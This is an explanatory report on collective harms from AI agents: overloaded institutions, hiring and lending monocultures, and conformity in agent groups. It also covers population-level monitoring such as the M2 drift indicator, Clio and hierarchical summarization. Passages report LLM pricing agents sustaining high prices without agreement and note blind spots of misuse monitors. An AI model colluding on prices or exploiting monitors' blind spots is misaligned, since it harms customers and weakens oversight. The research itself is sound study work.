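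Employers have no duty to answer every applicant, so one that receives ten times as many applications can stop reading after the first hundred. This harms good candidates further down the pile. A carefully tailored letter used to help them stand out because it took time to write. Once every applicant's agent can write one, employers can no longer use it to tell who really wants the job. This problem differs from that of dishonest applications, which an employer could reject for what they contain.

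A small site that hosts code might have thousands of pages for every project, one for each past version of each file, and few people ever open them. If a hundred companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, each fetch all of these pages once a week at a polite speed, the site may slow down for the programmers who use it. Many sites publish a file that tells crawlers which pages not to fetch. A crawler that ignores this file fails a per-action check, so the owner should count such crawlers separately from the polite ones before deciding that the slowdown is a collective harm. Crawlers put their load on machines, and a site owner can add a server more easily than a court can add a judge.

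### Why a safer model wouldn't shorten the queue

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe officials' attention as a shared resource in a congestion game, a situation in which each person's best choice slows everyone down. Sending more submissions improves a person's chance of being noticed, but when everybody does it, nobody stands out and the channel gets slower. The agency also often has a legal duty to accept what people send.

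In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, which gives the revised version of the argument, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues hold that the overload persists however well developers align their models. Curl's experience supports this, because the maintainers' burden grew as the reports became more honest and accurate.

The revised version also considers a consultation that checks identities so that one person can't pose as many. Officials could still be misled, because they have learned to treat a clear, well-structured comment as a sign that its author knows or cares about the subject. AI makes that sign unreliable, even when every author is a real person with a real opinion. More staff would reduce the delay but wouldn't restore the lost information about which authors know or care about the subject.

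An overloaded agency will be tempted to demand more complicated forms or to sell faster handling. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers favour people with the money and skill to get past them. The barriers would also shorten the queue, so an inspector who looked only at delays would record an improvement even though some people with good cases had stopped applying.

They suggest redesigning consultations so that volume matters less. Participants could vote on short statements instead of writing comments, or officials could consult a randomly selected panel. Both designs need a way to confirm that each participant is a real person. They also want institutions to run simulations with growing numbers of AI-written submissions, to find out when officials can no longer tell what the public wants. These simulations would supply the numbers their argument lacks, although simulated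 citizens may not behave like real ones.

### The case for easier access

The effort it used to take to file a claim also kept out people with good claims. Someone who is ill, works two jobs or writes the official language badly may never have challenged a wrong decision about their benefits. If most of the new claimants are people like this, the failure was that too few claims were filed in earlier years, and the court is now doing work it should always have done.

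There is some evidence for this at curl as well. In December, Stenberg reported that more first-time authors had contributed code in 2026 than in any other year, and credited AI with giving many of them the help and confidence they needed. The project still had to limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time, partly because some people did not seem to understand what their agents had written.

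The security reports have a similar benefit, because fixing the serious flaws makes users safer, even if the work tires the maintainers. The flaws were in the code before anyone reported them, and criminals could use the same AI tools to find them. Stenberg wrote that the project had expected in May to publish 55 vulnerabilities in all of 2026, but by mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting.

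Institutions can use AI too. AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, gives every submission for 2027 an AI-generated review of its factual correctness, and curl uses AI to help check proposed code. When an office is near capacity, a small gain in speed shortens delays a lot. If AI raised the appeals office's capacity from 100 appeals a day to 110, the mean delay at 95 appeals a day would fall from a fifth of a day to a fifteenth.

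But that gain depends on how much of the work AI can take over. At curl and STOC, people still make the decisions. The OSS-Scanner batch is also a reason for caution about letting AI choose which cases people see. The scanner presented 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed with five. A filter with the same judgement would have passed all 45 on to the maintainers. In a public office, the opposite mistake would be worse, because a person whose claim the filter wrongly ranked last might never learn why nobody answered.

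Institutions may have years instead of decades to adapt to AI agents, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. They are replying to people who expect institutions to adapt without much planning, as they did to the printing press. Small bodies that set their own rules can move quickly. STOC wrote new rules between one conference and the next, and curl changed its procedures several times in a year. A court can't move that quickly if it needs new legislation to change its procedures.

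### Telling overload from overdue demand

A surge can consist of legitimate cases and still overload an institution. If the appeals office receives 110 good appeals a day, more than it can handle, each deserves an answer but the backlog grows. Investigators should therefore check separately whether the new cases have merit and how they affect everyone else.

To judge merit, the office could draw random samples of cases from recent months and from a year before agents were common, and have experienced staff decide both with the same care. With 400 cases in each sample, it could estimate the share that succeed to within about five percentage points. If the total number of cases has doubled and that share has held steady, about twice as many people with good cases are now coming forward. If the share has halved, the number of good cases has barely changed. The office should also record how much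 was at stake in each case, since the reports about combinations of options that nobody uses would count as successes even though little depends on them.

The next check is who sends the cases. Many first-time applicants from places that rarely applied before would suggest overdue demand, while the same people applying more often would suggest the congestion game. STOC's list names every author, so anyone with the earlier lists could calculate the newcomers' share of the rise.

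Tracking claims over time also helps to separate the two. People with old grievances need to raise them only once, so a surge of overdue claims should shrink as the office works through it. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that security reports may level off within a few years, as happened with an earlier method of automated testing. If duplicates and repeat applications keep rising, the office is not working through a backlog of unmet need.

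The harm shows up among people who would have applied anyway. The office can measure how long they wait, how many give up, and how many good cases fail because a decision came too late, then compare the figures from before and after the surge. To find out whether agents caused the surge, it can compare its growth in applications with that of a similar office where people have to apply in person. If applications grow equally fast at both, a change in the law or a rise in unemployment is a more likely cause.

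## Checking whether similar decisions shut people out or raise prices

Suppose ten lenders each reject 10% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten turn down the same person is one in ten billion, so almost everyone can get a loan somewhere. If all ten use the same model on the same data, they reject the same people, and 10% of applicants can't get a loan from any of them. An inspector who checked each lender separately would find a 10% rejection rate in both cases.

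The second case is a *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or signal, so they make the same errors. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest if every field is planted with the same crop variety.

Being rejected by every lender harms the people whom the shared model misjudges, because no other lender is likely to judge them correctly. But some of the 10% could never have repaid a loan, so being rejected everywhere doesn't harm them. With ten independent lenders, one would probably have lent to them by mistake.

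### Applicants whom every employer rejects

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned their results into a recommendation. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applicants, whom employers typically rejected without further review.

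Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had turned down 41.8% of applicants at random, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and the real figures were still well above it. In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and total rejection was about as common as it would have been if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

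Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. But the models all used results from largely the same games, and pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once had those results used in every application for most of a year. Using the same data about applicants can therefore have much the same effect as using the same model.

Each of these people was suitable for some job. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation where people applied only for the kinds of positions that similar applicants had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

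### Does monoculture leave more people without a job?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture, where many employers use the same algorithm, doesn't leave more people without work when the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on the list, so a rejection from one employer doesn't imply a rejection from all. Monoculture leaves more people out only if each employer hires everybody above a fixed score, in which case the number of jobs isn't fixed.

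This objection is strong for jobs but weaker for loans. A lender that considers more applicants creditworthy can often make more loans, so the calculation for ten lenders is more realistic than it would be for ten employers with one vacancy each.

Even if the number of people without jobs stays the same, a shared algorithm might leave out the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose two employers each have one job to fill. One ranks Amir first, Bella second and Chris third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order, so Amir and Chris get the jobs. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, Bella still doesn't get a job.

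They are more concerned that a shared system that always recommends whoever it currently rates highest may never correct a rating that a few unlucky results made too low. In their simulations, several systems that kept their information separate identified the better of two options more often than one shared system did.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a shared algorithm. They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that each firm would be right to adopt, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

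A small example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. With human recruiters, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. With the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46. The recruiters therefore put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

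| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236 points, less than the 1.241 each would get if both relied on their recruiters. The firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiters would have given a second opinion.

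The loss here is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a broader hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Hedden and Raghavan add that firms could pool their information. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates hired better candidates than the firms did separately. This solves the accuracy problem but doesn't help the candidates ranked lowest, because every firm would still use the same ranking.

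### How often language models make the same mistakes

Monoculture may persist even when firms buy models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

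Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would have been 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants at random, and 75% if all had used the same model. Using a variety of models therefore left out far fewer people than sharing one model, but far more than independent decisions would have. Some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job.

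Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair. Correlated errors make extra opinions less useful. If the errors of *N* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4.

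Part of this similarity seems to come from post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions after it has learned to predict text. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models pairs of invented applicants for graduate jobs and asked which of the two to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before post-training and 17.3% after it.

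Most of the increase probably reflects better judgement, because post-trained models paid more attention to qualifications and so agreed more about who had them. But after post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues gave the older and younger versions of each applicant the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain the difference. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants during post-training, so an older applicant rejected by one model had less chance with the others.

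Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how researchers measure such agreement. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70%. From those scores alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is 66%, even if the models' errors are unrelated among questions of the same difficulty, because the same questions are hard for both.

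When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard the questions were, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can also hide a real monoculture. If all the models in a study share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. Models from OpenAI appeared unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but clearly related once they included other companies' models.

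When ten lenders reject the same applicant, the way to fix the problem depends on why they agree, even though the reason makes no difference to the applicant. If their models share a mistaken assumption, a lender that uses a different method will find good customers among the people the others reject. If those people's records contain too little information for any model, lenders need better data.

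### A lending rule that treats equal scores equally

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, presents a formal counterexample in which lenders also have poor data on some applicants. It compares two groups who are equally creditworthy on average. People in one group have long credit histories, so lenders can estimate their creditworthiness fairly precisely. People in the other have "thin files", with few past loans or bills to go on, so the estimates are noisier.

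Each component of the lending system, such as an agent that handles one type of loan, calculates a cautious score:

score = estimate − *λ* × noise + random error.

Here *λ* sets how much the component deducts from a score for uncertainty. The component approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. In the simulation, the noise is 0.30 for long files and 0.65 for thin ones, so with *λ* at 0.3, people with long files lose 0.09 points and people with thin files lose 0.195. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two applicants would both score 0.6 without the deduction. Ignoring random error, the applicant with the long file scores 0.51 and gets the loan, while the one with the thin file scores 0.405 and doesn't.

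The per-action check in the example tests whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component always passes. Yet the group with thin files has a lower approval rate, so the system can break a rule that limits how much approval rates differ between groups.

The researchers then simulated 200 such components. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05, the limit they had set, to 0.41, even though no component violated the local check. In a second version, whenever the gap across all the components exceeded the limit, a monitor reduced the authority of the most cautious tenth and corrected the scoring. This held the gap at 0.052.

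De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues make clear that these figures don't estimate what would happen in a bank. The components are simple formulas instead of language models, and the simulation's settings raise *λ* over time, so the growing gap is built in. The monitor also gets the true gap immediately, whereas a real bank would have incomplete data on who belongs to which group and would learn about problems late.

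The example also shows less about populations than it seems to, because a single component using this score would already approve fewer people with thin files. An inspector who compared that component's approval rates for the two groups would find the problem without looking at the other 199. The local check misses the problem because it tests for consistency, while the rule for the whole system is about approval rates. If every component passed the approval-rate test and received a similar mix of applicants, the gap for the whole system would be small too, because the overall rates are averages of the components' rates.

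The counterexample therefore proves that decisions can pass one kind of local check and still produce an unfair overall result, but the first remedy it suggests is a better local check.

### What only the population shows

That remedy would leave some unfairness in place. Suppose each of the ten lenders rejects exactly 10% of applicants with long files and 10% of applicants with thin files, so no lender shows a gap between the groups. For people with long files, each lender looks at different parts of the record, so the rejections are independent and almost everyone gets a loan somewhere. For people with thin files, all ten lenders rely on the same single score from a credit bureau, so they reject the same 10%, who can't get a loan from any of them. Detecting this difference requires following the same applicants from lender to lender.

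Small gaps can also build up when an application has to pass several agents in turn. Suppose one agent checks identity, another checks income and a third sets the credit limit, and each passes people with little credit history at 90% of the rate for everyone else. These people get through all three at only 73% of the others' rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An inspector who checked each agent separately and tolerated a 10% shortfall would have approved all three.

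A gap may also be too small to detect in any one component. With 200 applicants from each group, chance can easily produce a difference of five percentage points in approval rates, so nobody could be confident that a three-point gap was real. Pooling the records of 200 such components would make a real three-point gap obvious.

Pooling records can also hide a problem. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. That ratio of 0.90 is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had ratios significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. An inspector therefore needs figures for each component, for the whole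 population, and for individual people as they move between components.

### Biases that appear when agents influence one another

The agents discussed so far decide separately. If agents can see one another's choices, a group may develop a bias that no agent has alone. Lee and colleagues point to 2025 experiments by Ashery and co-authors, in which agents settled on shared conventions through repeated interactions, without a leader. The groups developed strong preferences even when individual agents had none, so testing one agent would not have revealed the bias. The experiments were narrow, with two competing conventions and otherwise identical agents.

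Groups can also hold to a view that goes against their members' own leanings. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 agents with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported, then chose a side. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

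For almost every model and topic, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same formula:

*P* = ½ (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* measures the current majority, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first. The agent's own leaning is *h*, and *β* is how strongly the agent responds to *m* and *h* together. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

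A group can get stuck when *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports the second, it chooses the first only about 6% of the time. Each agent that switches to the second opinion makes the majority larger, and the group settles with about 96% supporting it, even though its members lean towards the first. With a stronger leaning (*h* = 0.3), the group would eventually return to the first opinion.

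Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the topics with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and on 30% with one version of ChatGPT. But they got stuck only if a large majority started with the view opposite to the group's usual opinion. Groups that started evenly split moved towards their usual opinion. On some topics, groups ended up at their usual opinion from every starting point. Gemma agents, for example, always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels.

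De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds. On one topic, the original 50 agents kept the new opinion even after the stubborn ones were removed. They warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, but this example needed 35, which would be hard to miss in a system with controlled membership. Adding that many unnoticed would be easier on the open internet, where one person can run many agents.

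These were statements of opinion with no consequences, and "misaligned" meant only that a group had moved away from its usual view, which wasn't necessarily the right one. The result would matter for lending if agents could see that other lenders had refused an applicant. A few early refusals, perhaps due to an error in a file, might then lead the other agents to refuse too. A bank can reduce this risk by hiding other lenders' decisions from its agent until the agent has made its own.

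*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) had groups of language models openly discuss and judge income and credit data, and found no way to predict a group's bias from its members' biases. Discussion sometimes reduced bias, but only slightly.

### High prices without an agreement

Similar decisions can also harm customers. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and each has an agent that sets its price. If both charge a high price, the shops share the customers and each earns £50 a day. If one agent undercuts the other, its shop earns £90 that day, but the other shop then cuts its price too, and from then on each earns only £10 a day.

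Whether undercutting pays depends on how patient the agents are. With a daily discount factor of *δ*, keeping the price high is worth 50/(1 − *δ*) in total, and undercutting is worth 90 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it high is worth more when *δ* is above 0.5. Two reasonably patient agents can therefore keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the other to respond to a cut. An inspector who checked one shop would see an agent that set its own price and had no contact with its rival.

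According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), economists began to worry in about 2015 that pricing software might learn on its own to set *supracompetitive* prices (prices above the competitive level). In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error could do this in simulated markets without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended this work to language models in 2024, asking whether they reach high prices when nobody has told them to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that language models do collude in such experiments, under a variety of prompts, and may do so faster than the older programs.

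The same paper questions whether this would happen in real markets, because earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents. It finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the kettle example, a shop whose agent has a *δ* of 0.4 gains by undercutting, and the other shop can't keep the price up alone. Variety among agents protects customers here, as it protects job applicants whom one model misjudges. But if most shops buy their agent from the same supplier, the agents may well be equally patient.

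We don't yet know how common the problem is outside the laboratory. Economists have studied older pricing software in real markets, including German petrol stations and Amazon, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automatic repricing is widespread on Amazon. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that companies have adopted language models too recently to produce enough public data. Researchers have meanwhile moved on to markets that mix different models (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026) and to ways of preventing collusion (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026).

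*Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The customers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement. If many customers use the same shopping agent, a seller that discovers one of the agent's biases can profit from all those customers.

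A high price doesn't prove that agents are holding prices up together. Both shops may pay more for kettles than they used to, or both agents may have started from the same recommended price. An investigator with copies of the agents could run them in a simulated market, keep costs fixed and force one agent to cut its price. If the other agent responds with a sharp cut and both prices later climb back, the threat of retaliation is probably keeping prices high. If the other agent hardly reacts, the investigator should look for a shared cost or starting price.

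## Measuring outcomes across a population of agents

The checks described so far all rely on population-wide figures, such as the share of applicants whom every lender rejects. Those figures depend on which people, period, and comparison the investigator chooses. Two careful investigators can therefore study the same agents and disagree about whether the agents did harm.

### Six choices to make before counting

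To find out whether AI assistants make appointments harder to get, the clinic whose booking website slowed down has to make six choices. It should write them down before looking at any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever figures look best or worst.

The clinic first decides which agents to count. It wants to include every assistant that visits its site, whichever company runs it, but published figures on AI use usually cover a narrower group. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer accounts, leaving out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the products for businesses and schools, so it understates use at work. With a similar gap in its count, the clinic could miss an employer's agents that book health checks for hundreds of staff.

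The next step is to identify the people who might be affected. A count of website visitors would leave out patients who book by phone and those who have stopped trying to book.

The time window matters because harm can be brief or slow. If the site fails for ten minutes every morning at eight, when the clinic releases new appointments, it still works 99.3% of the time, so an average over the whole day can hide the failure. A window of a few days can be too short to show a gradual decline like that of the shared energy reserve.

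The statistic should measure the harm itself. If 95 patients wait two days and five wait 40, the average wait is 3.9 days, which sounds acceptable. The share of patients who wait more than two weeks would reveal the problem.

The clinic then needs a baseline. It can use last year's figure, but if last year was bad, an equally bad result will look normal. It therefore helps to also estimate the best result possible with the same number of doctors. If perfect scheduling would still leave 6% of patients without an appointment, the assistants are not to blame for that 6%.

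Finally, the clinic sets a threshold for acting and names the person who will act. A threshold that chance would cross in 5% of weeks produces two or three false alarms a year. If the clinic watches 20 groups of patients separately, it can expect about one a week. A stricter threshold avoids most of these false alarms, but harm to a small group may continue longer before anyone notices.

### Simulating a population before release

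A developer can look for collective harm before release by running many copies of an agent together. Willis and colleagues designed part of their study of resource games as such a test. They used groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, varied the share with selfish strategies, and ran 200 games for each mix. Their minimum standard is that a group does well when most of its members put the group first. Ideally, results also worsen only gradually as the selfish share grows. If results collapse at a certain mix, the developer knows which populations are a concern.

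They score each result on the same scale as the earlier welfare figures, where the worst possible total is 0% and the best is 100%. A small version of their collective-risk game shows why the best feasible outcome is a useful reference. Each of four players can keep one point or contribute it, and each player receives two points if at least two contribute. The best total is 10, when exactly two contribute. The worst is 3, when only one does and the contribution is wasted. If all four contribute, the total is 8 and the group scores 71%. If nobody contributes, it scores 14%. A developer who measured only how often agents contributed would rank the group in which all four contribute first, although only two contributions were needed.

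For a booking site, the developer could estimate the best outcome by having a single program with full information allocate all the appointments. The test should also mix the new agent with older versions and competitors' agents, since agents from several companies use the real site. The developer can tell which factor caused a failure by changing one at a time, such as the number of agents or how often they retry.

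Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a rule for taking turns that works with a few agents but fails with many, because agents flood the channel to get in first. They also point out that the more complex a simulation is, the harder it is to work out what caused its results. Some simulations are large, including one with 10,000 agents, but those agents had cooperative goals, unlike assistants competing for the same appointments.

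The agents in Willis and colleagues' test also follow strategies that a model wrote in advance. This lets developers read the strategies and reject bad ones before release, but an assistant that decides what to do at each step may behave differently. Developers therefore have good reason to delay a release that fails the simulation, but passing is only weak evidence that the release is safe.

### Comparing what agents do with what was expected

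After release, the behavior of a population of agents can change greatly before any agent does something forbidden, so a monitor that only counts forbidden actions would miss the change. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander propose an indicator, *M*₂, that compares the whole mix of actions with the mix the institution expected.

The indicator is built on *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. Let *p* be the observed share of each type of action, *q* the expected share, and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is

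½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over all the types of action. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no action in common. The indicator reverses this scale, so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none:

*M*₂ = 1 − divergence / ln 2.

In the following example, a bank's agents can do three things with a loan application, all of them permitted.

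| Action | Expected share (*q*) | Observed share (*p*) | Average (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pass it to a member of staff | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ask for more documents | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The observed shares give 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.032. The middle row adds nothing because its observed and expected shares are equal. The same calculation for the expected shares gives about 0.040. The divergence is the average of the two, 0.036, so *M*₂ is 1 − 0.036/0.693, or about 0.95.

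A fifth of all decisions have moved from approvals to requests for documents, yet *M*₂ is still 0.95, close to 1. Whether that is worrying depends on the number of decisions. With a sample of 400 and no real change, *M*₂ would fall below about 0.997 by chance only one time in 20, so 0.95 would be a clear warning. It wouldn't show whether the agents had become too cautious, applicants had started sending incomplete forms, or something else had changed.

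De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared *M*₂ with a count of forbidden actions in a simulation with eight types of action, one of them forbidden, and 400 sampled decisions at each step. A violation occurred when forbidden actions exceeded 10% of the total. They set both monitors to give false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift. *M*₂ gave warning a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the count.

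The researchers designed the drift to appear first in harmless actions. For 70 steps, the agents changed only how often they took each permitted action, and the forbidden one became more common afterwards. The long warning therefore reflects the design, and counting forbidden actions might have worked just as well if they had increased from the start. The researchers acknowledge this and have not yet compared *M*₂ with simpler methods such as cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance.

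*M*₂ also misses any harm that leaves the overall mix unchanged. If the agents approved more applicants with long credit histories and correspondingly fewer with thin files, the three shares could stay as expected. The bank can reduce this risk by calculating *M*₂ separately for each group, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

### Looking for patterns across conversations

An institution like the bank knows which actions to count, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant often doesn't, because people use the assistant for so many things. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations.

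*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model first notes features of each conversation, such as the task and the language. The system groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system then discards groups that have too few conversations or accounts, or whose summaries contain private information. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it skips this filtering and can trace results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised employees see those results.

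In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Grouping conversations can therefore reveal patterns that checking each action separately would miss. Collective harm is harder to recognise because there may be no coordination to find. If thousands of drivers separately asked Claude to appeal against parking fines, Clio might show a large and growing number of appeals, but the conversations wouldn't show how long the queue at the appeals office was. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't directly observe effects outside the conversations.

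In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. At that rate, it would misplace about 6,000 out of 100,000 real conversations. If one in twelve of those, or 500, landed in a category that should contain 500, the category would double in size. Clio is therefore more reliable for common uses than for rare ones.

In spring 2026, three outside research groups used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, so the results depended on how the questions were worded. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection, but it contains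 more casual and creative use than the real data, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories with the real data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. The question therefore needs an option such as "nothing notable", or the measured harm will be too high.

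Anthropic added a second method when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. A request to click a button may come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system in which a model summarises each interaction, then combines many of these summaries into a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions so that staff can check them.

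Staff rated 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether there was harm. Those figures don't cover the overall reports, whose quality is harder to measure. Each report also usually covers a single user, so this method can catch one person whose agent clicks 10,000 times but would miss the same number of clicks spread across 10,000 people's agents.

Google's newer system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), provides a formal privacy guarantee by combining grouping and summaries with differential privacy. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images. They set the total privacy budget for their statistics at no more than 0.04, so one conversation can make any published result at most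 about 4% more likely.

That study described ordinary use and was not designed to detect harm. But its approach suits measuring collective harm quite well, because an overseer needs totals and has no offender to identify. It is less suitable when the harmed group is small, since Tucker-Ray and colleagues left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

Other new systems are meant for business customers who don't want an AI company to keep their data. OpenAI's earlier checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's rule that business customers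 using its strongest models must let Anthropic keep data for 30 days. In September, Anthropic followed with an alternative that stores the monitoring data in cloud systems the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026).

Both companies designed these systems to detect misuse. To find a collective harm, somebody would also have to add up individually harmless actions across thousands of customers, which is harder if each customer's records stay separate.

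### How accurate figures can mislead

A total can stay the same while outcomes for one group get much worse. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 800 use an assistant and 200 don't. At first, 10% of each group can't get an appointment within two weeks, or 100 people in all. A year later, the figure is 7.5% for patients with an assistant and 20% for the rest. The total is still 100 people (60 plus 40), but the rate for patients without an assistant has doubled.

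Changes in the total are even harder to interpret when people move between groups. Suppose 200 patients use assistants and 5% of them fail to get an appointment, compared with 15% of the 800 patients without assistants. That makes 130 failures. If 600 more patients then start using assistants, and the failure rates rise to 8% with an assistant and 20% without, the total falls to 104 even though both rates have risen. The patients who switched may well have gained, so the improvement in the total can be real. But the 200 patients still without assistants may be worse off, or they may be the ones who always had the most trouble booking. The clinic would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

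Comparing people who use agents with people who don't can also give the wrong answer. In the first example, patients with assistants fail 7.5% of the time and the others 20%, so assistants look helpful. But if the assistants are taking appointments that other patients would have had, part of that difference is harm to the patients without them. The clinic needs to know how all its patients would do if nobody used an assistant. It could turn assistants away in randomly chosen weeks and compare all patients' results in those weeks with results in the other weeks. It would be easier to compare the clinic with a nearby one that has no assistants, but patients who can't book at the first clinic may try the second and make it busier too.

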